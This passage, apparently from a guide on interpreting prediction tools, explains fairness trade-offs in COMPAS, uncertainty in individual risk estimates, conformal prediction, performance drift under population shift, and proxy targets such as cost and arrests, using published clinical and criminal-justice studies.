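| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica argued that the tool was biased because its mistakes differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely not to have been flagged. Northpointe replied that a flag meant much the same for both groups, as the last row shows. Other researchers who defended the tool found that its scores were well calibrated by race.

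Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that they could hardly have come out otherwise. Rearranging the formula for positive predictive value (PPV), with b again as the base rate, gives the false positive rate, or the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags:

false positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

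If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same sensitivity. If COMPAS had a PPV of 61% and a sensitivity of 63% for both races (ProPublica's figures for all defendants), then with the base rates in the table, its false positive rates would be about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, so most of the gap that ProPublica found would remain.

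Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities, without any threshold. Let x be the average probability a tool gives to people who do not reoffend, and y the average it gives to those who do. Balanced errors require x and y to be the same in both groups. Calibration within a group requires its average probability to equal its base rate b, so

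(1 − b)x + by = b, and therefore x / (1 − y) = b / (1 − b)

The left side of the second equation is the same for both groups, so the right side must be too, which means the groups have equal base rates. The only exception is a perfect tool, with x = 0 and y = 1, for which the fraction on the left is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a tool can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The result applies both to software and to human judges who estimate risks.

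The 1,000 patients show how large the conflict can be. If the tool now gives each half its correct probability, 30% with an affected parent and 10% without, and flags everyone above 20%, it flags all 350 healthy people with an affected parent and none of the 450 healthy people without one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make the same point about weather. A forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain each day and another city 20%, and it rains that often in each. The mayor of the wetter city complains that its sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than the other city's, though they were just as sunny. Because nobody could have picked out those days in advance, the researchers consider unequal error rates weak evidence of discrimination.

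This defence does not make the errors harmless. Chouldechova considers a hypothetical policy that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If the two penalties were a year apart, then at the false positive rates in the table, Black defendants who never reoffend would receive penalties averaging 2.6 months longer than those of white defendants who never reoffend. The base rates are also open to question, because ProPublica defined reoffending by new arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do.

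A judge deciding what one defendant's score means needs the scores to be calibrated, because otherwise the same score would mean different risks in different groups. Error rates matter more to whoever decides what should happen to people who are flagged. A court can keep the same probabilities and still respond with supervision or help instead of detention, which changes how much harm a false positive does.

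The figures for both races also need correcting. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing mistake had raised the measured overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affected error rates, but it did change predictive values. With ProPublica's likelihood ratio of 1.94 and the corrected base rate, about 52% of flagged defendants reoffend, not 61%.

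### One person, many groups

A white woman in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 9 belongs to several groups with different reoffending rates. In ProPublica's data, 59% of white defendants with scores of 5 or more reoffended, compared with 47.5% of women rated high risk. Her age, criminal record and job history put her in further groups with their own rates. Philosophers call the question of which rate to use the reference-class problem. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, conclude from it that "truly individual risks do not exist". A model's estimate is the rate among people with the same values on the predictors it uses, so different predictors would give a different rate.

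A sensible rule is to use the narrowest relevant group for which there is enough data. But narrower groups contain fewer past cases, so their rates are less certain. Two equally narrow groups can also have different rates, with too few people belonging to both to estimate a combined rate.

Some people conclude that we can learn nothing about individuals from group data, and Gray and colleagues come close to this view. They object that a phrase like "31 out of 100 similar patients" directs attention to an average, when the doctor has to find the best decision for this patient. They also consider it a mistake to rely on a single dataset, because every patient is unique.

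The average is relevant to each patient even though every patient is unique. Suppose a doctor sees 100 women she cannot tell apart on any relevant evidence, and 31 of them have sleep apnea. Any reasoning she applies to one applies equally to the rest, so the policy that works best for the 100 is also her best choice for each. Refusing to use group data would not give her individual knowledge, because her clinical experience also consists of other patients. Barreñada and colleagues deny that individual risks exist, but they still hold that a benefit to the population is enough to justify using a model.

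The objection is partly right, because once the doctor learns something relevant that the model left out, the patient belongs to a different group and the stated rate no longer applies as it stands. In court, it can also be unfair to detain a defendant for what similar people did, even when the rate is informative about her.

### How much the number depends on the model

Models that use the same predictors and look equally good can still give the same patient very different probabilities. Barreñada and colleagues tested this with ovarian tumours. They used the same six predictors throughout and made 594 combinations of other reasonable choices, such as the type of model, the way of measuring the tumour and the hospital that supplied the training data (Leuven, Rome or Malmö). They trained each combination on 100 random samples and applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 patients.

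When only the sample varied, more data made the estimates for each patient vary much less. With 400 training patients, the middle 95% of estimates for a patient spanned 22 percentage points on average, and with 10,000 it spanned 4. When all the choices varied, the average span was still 39 points with 10,000 training patients, and for one patient it covered almost the whole scale from 0 to 100%. At a threshold of 10%, an average of 11% of models disagreed with the majority about what to do with a patient. Yet the average AUROC stayed at about 0.93 throughout.

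Some of that spread came from bad models. Individual AUROCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and a few models would have led to worse decisions than using no model. The tumours were also often malignant, which leaves more room for estimates to vary than a rare condition would. But all the models used the same six predictors, and changing these would probably have widened the spread. A hospital normally has one model, so its doctors don't see how much other models' estimates would have differed.

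Developers can measure the part of this uncertainty that comes from the sample. In bootstrapping, they repeatedly draw random patients from their data, allowing repeats, and refit the model each time. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, did this 10,000 times for two models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, one built on 40,830 patients and the other on 500 of them. The model built on 500 patients gave one patient a 24% risk, but 95% of the refitted estimates for that patient fell between about 8% and 58%.

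Such an interval is most useful when compared with the threshold for acting. If all of it lies on one side, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If it straddles the threshold, a further test may be worthwhile. When a decision cannot wait, the average of the refitted estimates is the figure to compare with the threshold. Riley and colleagues describe a man who wants a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer is at least 5%. The model's equation gives 5.1%, but the average over the refitted models is 4.7%, so he would not have the biopsy.

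A bootstrap interval doesn't account for the choices that Barreñada and colleagues varied. In their study, with 10,000 training patients, those choices made the average span about ten times as wide. A narrow interval therefore shows that the developers had plenty of data, but not whether another reasonable model would give a similar estimate. Calibration plots compare estimates with outcomes in new patients. In a breast cancer example from Riley and colleagues, patients with an estimated 20% risk of recurrence had an actual rate between 25% and 45%. That range applies to the group as a whole, and the risks of individual patients within it may differ a great deal.

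### Prediction intervals and conformal sets

A prediction interval gives a range for the outcome itself, such as the number of days a patient will spend in hospital, whereas the intervals above give a range for a probability. If a tool's 90% prediction intervals work as intended, nine in ten of them contain the actual number. For a category, such as a diagnosis, the equivalent is a list of possible answers. Conformal prediction is a method for building intervals and lists that contain the true outcome at a chosen rate.

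Suppose a tool gives probabilities for several diagnoses, and a hospital has 99 past patients whose diagnoses are known and whose records were not used to train it. The hospital notes the probability the tool gave to each patient's correct diagnosis, ranks these 99 numbers from highest to lowest, and takes the 90th, say 12%, as a cut-off. For each new patient, the tool then lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 12%. If a breathless patient had probabilities of 60% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure and 9% for a blood clot in the lung, the tool would list only pneumonia and heart failure.

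The list has at least a 90% probability of containing the correct diagnosis. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the probability for her correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a combined ranking, and it reaches the cut-off in 90 of them. With n past patients and a target of 1 − α, the cut-off is the number in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This works even if the tool's probabilities are not calibrated. A poor tool gives low probabilities to correct diagnoses, which lowers the cut-off and makes the lists longer.

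The guarantee holds on average over patients, not for any one patient. If 900 of 1,000 patients have a common type of case and their lists include the correct diagnosis 95% of the time, the overall rate will still be 90% even if the lists for the other 100 include it only 45% of the time. Lists with a single entry may be wrong more than 10% of the time, while a list of every possible diagnosis is certain to include the correct one.

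For a rare disease, the guarantee can be almost worthless. If 2% of patients have the disease, a tool that answers "no disease" for everyone is right 98% of the time but misses every case. Developers can set separate cut-offs for patients with and without the disease, so that "disease" appears on the list for at least 90% of those who have it. This requires enough past cases of the disease. Similarly, a guarantee for each ethnic group or age band requires enough past patients in each.

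The method also doesn't account for how harmful a mistake would be. The breathless patient's list omitted a lung clot because its 9% probability was below the cut-off, but a clot can kill within hours, and a doctor should usually test for one at that probability. The guarantee depends on new patients resembling the past ones. If the hospital buys a different scanner or starts to admit sicker patients, lists built with the old cut-off may be right much less than 90% of the time, and doctors won't be able to tell from the lists alone.

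## Cases unlike those the tool was tested on

Every accuracy figure comes from a particular set of people. Population shift is any difference between the cases a tool was built or tested on and the cases people now use it on. The new patients may be older, the disease rarer or the scanner newer. Some shifts make a tool's probabilities less accurate without affecting how well it ranks patients, and others do the reverse, so it helps to know what has changed.

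### Ranking and calibration can fail separately

Whether a tool's calibration or its AUROC changes depends partly on whether the tool predicts an effect from its causes, as van Amsterdam explains in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024). A prognosis usually does. For example, a tool might use a man's age and cholesterol to estimate his risk of a heart attack in the next ten years. A new clinic may have older patients, but two men with the same age and cholesterol should have about the same risk in either clinic. The probabilities therefore stay calibrated, but the AUROC changes because it depends on how widely the patients' risks are spread.

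Suppose half of one clinic's patients have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk, and a tool states every risk correctly. Its AUROC is 0.74. In a second clinic, half the patients have a 25% risk and half have a 35% risk. Both clinics have a base rate of 30%, and the tool again states every risk correctly, but its AUROC in the second clinic is only 0.56. The lower AUROC gives a doctor there no reason to trust a stated risk of 35% any less.

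Diagnosis usually means inferring a cause from its effects. A heart attack causes chest pain and changes in the heart's electrical trace in much the same way wherever the patient is seen. The share of people with chest pain who are having a heart attack, however, differs between a family doctor's office and a cardiac unit. When a tool moves from one setting to the other, its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC should therefore stay the same, but its probabilities will be wrong until someone corrects them for the new base rate.

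Van Amsterdam checked this against a registry of cardiovascular models and found that AUROC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. This evidence is weak because only 16 of the 1,170 validations were of diagnostic models. Many tools use both causes and effects of the condition they predict. Sepsis models, for example, use age, which affects the risk of sepsis, and blood pressure, which sepsis lowers, so neither their ranking of patients nor their probabilities can be assumed to hold in cases unlike those they were tested on.

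*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 cardiovascular models on a different mix of patients, drawn from clinical trials. The median AUROC was 0.76 in the original data and 0.64 in the trials. Trials often admit a narrow range of patients, who are harder to rank by risk. Adjusting for this raised the median to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from the patients being more alike. Much of the rest probably came from flaws in the models themselves.

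A tool's performance tends to drop more the less new cases resemble the original ones. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* graded test populations by how closely they resembled the original patients. The models' ability to tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones fell by a median of 3.7% in closely related populations, 9.0% in related ones and 17.2% in distant ones. Of the 1,382 cardiovascular models in the paper's registry, 58% had never been externally validated.

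When the base rate changes, other things usually change too. Van Calster and colleagues report that several models for diagnosing ovarian cancer had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 at specialist cancer centres, where 26% of the tumours were malignant, and 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere, where 10% were. A difference in base rate alone should not change the AUROC, so perhaps the cancers at specialist centres were also easier to recognise.

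### More false positives at Veterans Affairs

The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million veterans for their risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. The score, called Care Assessment Needs, is a percentile from 0 to 99, and several offices treat 90 or above as high risk. For *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), Kolla, Linn and colleagues calculated the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked the outcomes by the following March. Among veterans scoring 90 or above, the share who were hospitalized or died (the positive predictive value) fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false positive rate rose, adding 18,288 false positives to roughly 450,000.

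Most of the decline came from the drop in the base rate from 3.8% to 3.0%. Combining the new base rate with the 2016 sensitivity and false positive rate gives a positive predictive value of 14.9%, close to the actual figure. AUROC stayed stable. Percentiles hide this kind of change because they only rank veterans relative to one another. The score marked about 550,000 veterans as high risk each year, regardless of how many were likely to need hospital care.

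The probabilities behind the percentiles also became less accurate for the veterans at highest risk. Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs that had shifted most, but the drift was no smaller. This again suggests that the base rate was the main cause.

They link the decline largely to the pandemic, when veterans had fewer visits, admissions and laboratory tests. The timing only partly fits, because the predictive value was still about 18% for the scores of December 2018 but dropped to 15.7% for those of December 2019, and most of the 90 days after that December had passed before American clinics closed. The pandemic may explain the further fall to 14.3% a year later, but some of that year's false positives may have been people who were as ill as before but stayed away from hospital.

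The drift also undermined a measure of the quality of care. Between 2018 and 2020, the share of high-risk veterans who had a palliative care visit barely changed, from 2.9% to 2.8%. Among those who had a visit, the share who neither went into hospital nor died within the 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. Parikh, one of the researchers, warns in HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI* that policymakers could wrongly conclude that care was stable. He adds that palliative care can help people who are not about to die, so these patients' visits were not necessarily wasted.

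### Better surgery, newer scanners

The link between inputs and outcome can change too. EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe its record on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001 its average estimate was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the average estimate had risen to 7.6%, partly because patients were older, but only 2.8% died. Better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had probably lowered the risk for patients of the same age with the same heart condition. AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed that the average estimate had become almost three times the actual death rate. If a treatment helped some kinds of patient much more than others, the tool would also become worse at ranking patients by risk.

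A successful tool can cause this kind of shift. If staff act on high scores and prevent some of the deaths, the tool's risk estimates will look too high, even though they were accurate for patients who received the old care.

Equipment affects what a score or threshold means. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography tool, which flags women for recall for more tests, on past scans of 115,973 women from five British screening services. Its performance was similar across three manufacturers' machines, but at the same threshold it flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one. A breakdown by manufacturer alone would have hidden this gap. Differences between the two groups of women may explain some of it.

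A tool's apparent accuracy can also depend on the equipment. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner, the urgency of the order and other details of how the hospital handled the scan, it fell to 0.52, little better than guessing. At a hospital that used its scanners differently, the link between these details and fractures could disappear or reverse.

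Recording practice also varies between staff. Among 40 clinicians who examined ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from almost none to about 20%. Those with high figures said they had asked more thoroughly. Asking more thoroughly can make a model less accurate if its developers fitted it to careless records, because the patients recorded as "yes" are then a different group.

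Over time, all these changes happen together. Kelly and colleagues set their tool's threshold using scans from around 2016, then ran it in 2023 at 12 London sites without letting it affect care. In the two services that ran the sites, the tool would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. AUROC for cancers found at screening was still 0.98, but the old threshold no longer worked, so specificity fell. After the team raised the threshold, the tool's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

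The team noticed the excess recalls within about two weeks. An excess of missed cancers would have taken much longer to notice, because screening found only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women, and a cancer that everyone misses may not be found until the next screening three years later.

### Epic's tools outside Epic's tests

The first version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63 on nearly 40,000 stays at Michigan's university hospital in 2018 and 2019, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. It flagged almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those flagged had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At the threshold used there, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and a flag roughly doubled the odds that a patient had sepsis.

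Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores from after clinicians had acted. Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition less meaningful to hospitals and patients. Doctors need the Michigan figure because an alert is of little help after treatment has begun.

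The model's performance also varied with the mix of patients. At nine other American hospitals, its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest at the two where about 12% of stays involved sepsis, and highest at two where fewer than 5% did. The model also did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people.

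Results are similarly uneven for other Epic tools. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) covers 22 studies of more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites.

| What the Epic tool predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Average in outside studies | Range in outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
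| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death, for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The deterioration tool matched Epic's figure on average, but it would have performed much worse at a hospital at the bottom of its range than at one at the top. Some low scores come from unusual groups of patients. The readmission tool scored 0.51 among people receiving intravenous antibiotics at home. The end-of-life tool scored 0.82 among people aged 65 or over but 0.73 among people with metastatic cancer. Many of the cancer patients were at high risk, and a drop is expected when patients are more alike. But even 0.82 is below Epic's 0.89, so unusual patients do not explain the whole gap.

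According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that the studies mostly covered its first-generation models. It said hospitals can adapt some of the newer models to their own patients, and that it already advises customers to test models locally. The reply is fair for sepsis, since the second version did much better in the study by Wong and colleagues, but it does not show that the other tools have improved as much. For local training of the sepsis model, Epic recommends data from at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits, which a small hospital may take a long time to accumulate.

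A tool can still be useful when it is less accurate than its vendor reported. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined one such tool at two children's emergency departments, where an alert led to a short team meeting. After the tool was introduced, children with sepsis received fluids about 17 minutes sooner. They also received antibiotics 10 minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The study compared patients from before and after the tool's introduction, so other changes at the hospitals may also have helped.

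### Why one good result is not enough

One external validation shows that a tool worked in one setting, at one time, for one group of patients. Van Calster and colleagues therefore argue that no model is ever permanently validated. They describe a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that was tested on 24 groups of patients across 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, but in a new group it could plausibly be between 0.63 and 0.87. Deaths averaged 65% of the number predicted, but in a new group the figure could plausibly be between 23% and 189%. A hospital that relied on one good result could have ended up using a model that predicted more than four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many.

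A good result may also mean the test was easy. Van Amsterdam argues that if AUROC and calibration both stay the same at a new site, its patients were not meaningfully different from the original ones. It is more reassuring if one measure changes as expected and the other stays the same.

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues tested whether models could predict which people with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks of a trial. They had 1,513 patients from five trials and 217 predictors. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing scores 0.5. Models scored 0.72 on the patients used to build them. When the researchers repeatedly held back a tenth of a trial's patients for testing, the average was 0.60. On patients from a different trial it was 0.54, and only three of the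 20 pairings of training and test trials beat chance. Training on four trials and testing on the fifth also gave 0.54.

Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients differed too much between trials, that the trials had not collected the right data, or that outcomes depended on details of each trial. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, propose a simpler explanation, which is that a model with 217 predictors and so few patients can easily fit noise. They kept 33 predictors and drew patients at random from 18 trials to rule out differences between trials as the cause. One type of model then scored 0.61, but only 0.53 after they added 104 columns of random numbers.

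With the shorter list and 4,384 training patients, a combination of models reached 0.68 on three trials that were not used to develop it. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* reports that models built on people with long-standing schizophrenia and models built on people with a first episode of psychosis each predicted remission in the other group, with balanced accuracies of about 64% to 66%.

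These results count against the view that outcomes in schizophrenia depend too much on context to predict, but the predictions are still not strong. In the three unseen trials, 39% of patients went into remission. If sensitivity and specificity were both 68%, a patient predicted to go into remission would have about a 58% chance of it. Whichever explanation is right, a doctor could learn almost nothing about the next patient from the 0.72 that Chekroud and colleagues got on their original patients.

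Some tools perform well outside the setting they were built for. Duke Health built Sepsis Watch for its own hospitals. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments run by Summa Health, a community health system, and found AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.96. Emergency departments see patients with anything from a sprained ankle to a life-threatening illness, which probably makes ranking patients by risk easier than on a ward where everyone is ill. Summa would still have to check Duke's threshold on its own patients.

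### Small groups inside large studies

A tool can fail for a small group with little effect on its overall figure. The British mammography study included 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, about 1% of the total. If the tool had missed every cancer among them, its overall sensitivity of 54% would have fallen by about half a percentage point.

Kelly and colleagues compared the tool with the first human reader by age, ethnicity, breast density and deprivation, and saw no notable differences. For women of mixed ethnicity, the tool's sensitivity was 4.8 points lower than the reader's. At the study's overall cancer rate, that group would have had about 20 cancers, so the gap amounts to roughly one cancer. The data are compatible with a gap of anywhere from zero to 16 points. In the most deprived tenth of areas, the tool's sensitivity was 7 points higher than the reader's, but the true difference could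 be anywhere from 10 points lower to 24 points higher. Even a study of almost 116,000 women cannot rule out a serious gap in such groups, because fewer than 2% of them had cancer.

A tool can match the reader in every group and still be less accurate in some groups than in others, since the reader may also miss more cancers in some groups. The tool did better than the reader among women at their first screening, recalling 7.1% of them compared with the reader's 11.8% while finding at least as many cancers. It somewhat overestimated risk for Asian women and women in their fifties, though mostly at thresholds that no service used.

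Testers with enough cases to measure a gap in accuracy between groups can find a large one, as they did with one face-recognition algorithm's false matches among East Asian women. Finding no gap is reassuring only if the study could have detected one. A skin-cancer tool tested almost entirely on pale skin may have an excellent AUROC, but that score is very weak evidence of how well the tool would assess a mole on dark skin.

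### Questions to ask about one case

Suppose the mammography tool flags a 52-year-old woman of mixed ethnicity at her first screening, on the newer Hologic scanner.

She would have met the study's entry criteria, because it covered women aged 50 to 70 who attended routine screening. A 45-year-old who came in because she had found a lump would not have met them. Her chance of cancer before the scan would be much higher, so her doctor could take much less reassurance from the absence of a flag. Exclusions after entry also matter. Kelly and colleagues left 7% of the women out of their analysis, and the tool cannot process every scan.

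When inputs fall outside the range of the test data, what happens depends on the type of model. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a regression, as Dutta and colleagues note, and the second is a set of decision trees. If risk rose with temperature up to 40°C in the training data, a simple regression keeps raising it at 42°C, whether or not that is right. A decision tree treats 42°C like the highest temperatures in its training data. In both cases the user sees an ordinary score. A combination of inputs can also be unusual even when each value is common, such as dementia in a patient aged 30. The woman's age is in range, but only 4,692 women in the study had scans from the newer machine.

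The study probably included very few similar women. It covered 16,104 first screenings and 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity. If these characteristics were unrelated, about 157 women had both, and about six of those had a scan from the newer machine. Probably none of the six had cancer. The number of cases matters more than the number of people, and Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases. No study will meet that standard for every combination of characteristics, so the reader has to decide which ones are likely to affect the tool. Here the scanner is the clearest concern, because its effect on recalls was large and precisely measured.

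On the newer scanner, the tool flags too many women. Across the study, about one flagged woman in seven had a cancer that doctors found then or within about three years. If the tool finds the same share of cancers on the newer scanner but flags 10.9% of women, about one flagged woman in twelve would have such a cancer. Her flag is therefore weaker evidence than usual, though it may still justify another scan. In other cases, the direction of the error depends on what has changed. Stated risks are usually too high where the condition has become rarer or treatment has improved, and too low where patients are sicker in ways the tool does not record. If the direction is unknown, the best estimate is closer to the base rate for similar people than the tool's output is.

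When a patient is unlike those the tool was tested on, the doctor should set its output aside only if there is reason to think the tool would do worse on her than the person who would judge the case without it. A radiologist may have seen even fewer women like her than the study included, and the changes between 2016 and 2023 affected the human readers in London as well as the tool.

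## Substitute targets and information the tool lacks

A tool can mislead its user even if it ranks people correctly, gives well-calibrated probabilities and is used only on the kinds of cases its developers tested. These checks all compare its predictions with an outcome that the developers chose because they could measure it. That outcome is often a proxy target, a quantity that stands in for what the user cares about.

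### Cost in place of illness

Many American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex health needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used tool, which its developers had trained to predict the cost of a patient's care. Cost looked like a reasonable stand-in for need because caring for sick people usually costs more and billing records are easy to obtain.

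Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so a calibration check by race would have found little wrong. But the Black patients were considerably sicker. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, they averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients.

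To measure the effect, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained three models that differed only in the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The last figure is lower than the swap's 46.5% partly because the swap used patients' actual illnesses, which no model predicts perfectly. The tool's developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that a target combining health with cost removed 84% of the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the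 same score.

The new target, a count of chronic conditions, is still a proxy. A condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, so the count probably understates illness among people who rarely see a doctor. The best target also depends on the programme's purpose, and avoidable cost may be better than a count of illnesses if the aim is to prevent emergency admissions. A nurse choosing between two patients with the same cost-based score should expect the one with worse access to care to be sicker.

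### Arrest in place of crime

Tools that estimate the risk of reoffending have a similar problem. Nobody has a record of every crime, so developers usually train and test these tools on new arrests. Suppose 30% of released defendants in each of two districts commit another offence within two years. Police arrest half of these offenders in the first district and a quarter in the second, so the recorded rates are 15% and 7.5%. A tool calibrated on arrests will rate defendants from the first district twice as risky. Testing it on more arrest data will not reveal the mistake.

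If police respond to the scores by sending more patrols to the first district, they will make more arrests there and the recorded gap will grow. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a predictive policing algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimates based on a national survey suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

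How well arrests measure offending depends on the offence. Police learn of most murders, but they find out about drug possession mainly by searching people, so arrests are a much better proxy for murder than for drug possession. A judge also needs to know which arrests the tool counts. If the target is any new arrest, shoplifting counts as much as robbery, and a high score may be weak evidence of danger to the public.

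### Risk under past treatment

Even when the target is what a doctor cares about, such as death, the stated risk depends on how doctors treated earlier patients. In the 1990s, researchers built several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper et al., 1997) compared the methods. One model consisted of readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death.

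*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a project in which a model learned from patient records that people with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule described the past correctly, yet following it would have meant sending some of the most vulnerable patients home. The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for a simple regression. The team chose the regression because the network had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could inspect it for others like it.

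Let s be the share of similar past patients who received a treatment, r₁ their risk with it and r₀ their risk without it. A model trained on their records estimates

predicted risk = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀

Suppose 90% of pneumonia patients with asthma went to intensive care, where 4% died, and that 24% would die without intensive care. A tool trained on these patients' records would predict a 6% risk of death. A doctor deciding whether to send such a patient home needs the 24% figure, which nobody can work out from the 6% alone. If every patient with asthma had gone to intensive care, even the full records would contain no evidence of how these patients fare without it.

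A low stated risk may mean that past staff recognised a danger and treated it. It supports continuing their usual care, but using it to justify withholding that care can be a serious mistake. Developers can instead train a model to predict the risk under a specified treatment, but they need data from a randomised trial or from comparable patients who received different care.

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

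Some predictions stay accurate because the decisions based on them do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and it stops treating the patients with the lowest predicted survival. These patients have fast-growing tumours, which also respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the people it would have helped.

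Suppose the hospital used to give radiotherapy to 500 patients with slow-growing tumours and 500 with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 300 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 200 survive with it and 100 without it. The new policy withholds radiotherapy from the fast group, so 100 more patients die within six months. Yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. Staff who monitored only the AUROC would think the model had improved.

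Doctors sometimes use predictions in this way. The Manchester score, for example, is intended to prevent overtreatment of patients with small-cell lung cancer whose outlook is poor. That may be the right policy, but the score's accuracy cannot show whether it is.

A model's AUROC can fall because the model is helping patients. For example, if half of 1,000 patients have a 30% risk of a disease and half have a 10% risk, treating the high-risk half and cutting their risk to 15% prevents 75 cases but lowers the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that withdrew the model because of this drop would lose that benefit. Interpreting the change requires knowing what doctors did before they used the model. If they used to treat nobody and now treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome, a fall in AUROC suggests that the model is helping. If they used to treat everyone and now treat only patients with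 good prospects, as in the radiotherapy example, a rise suggests harm.

These conclusions come from a simplified setting in which the model adds one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody. In simulations of this setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found that harmful models could keep or improve their AUROC even when the treatment's effect differed little between groups.

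Calibration does not solve the problem either. The researchers prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start to act on it, their actions have not changed the rate of the predicted outcome in either group. This is because the model gives each group the same risk both times, and that risk can match the group's actual rate both times only if the rate has not changed. They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

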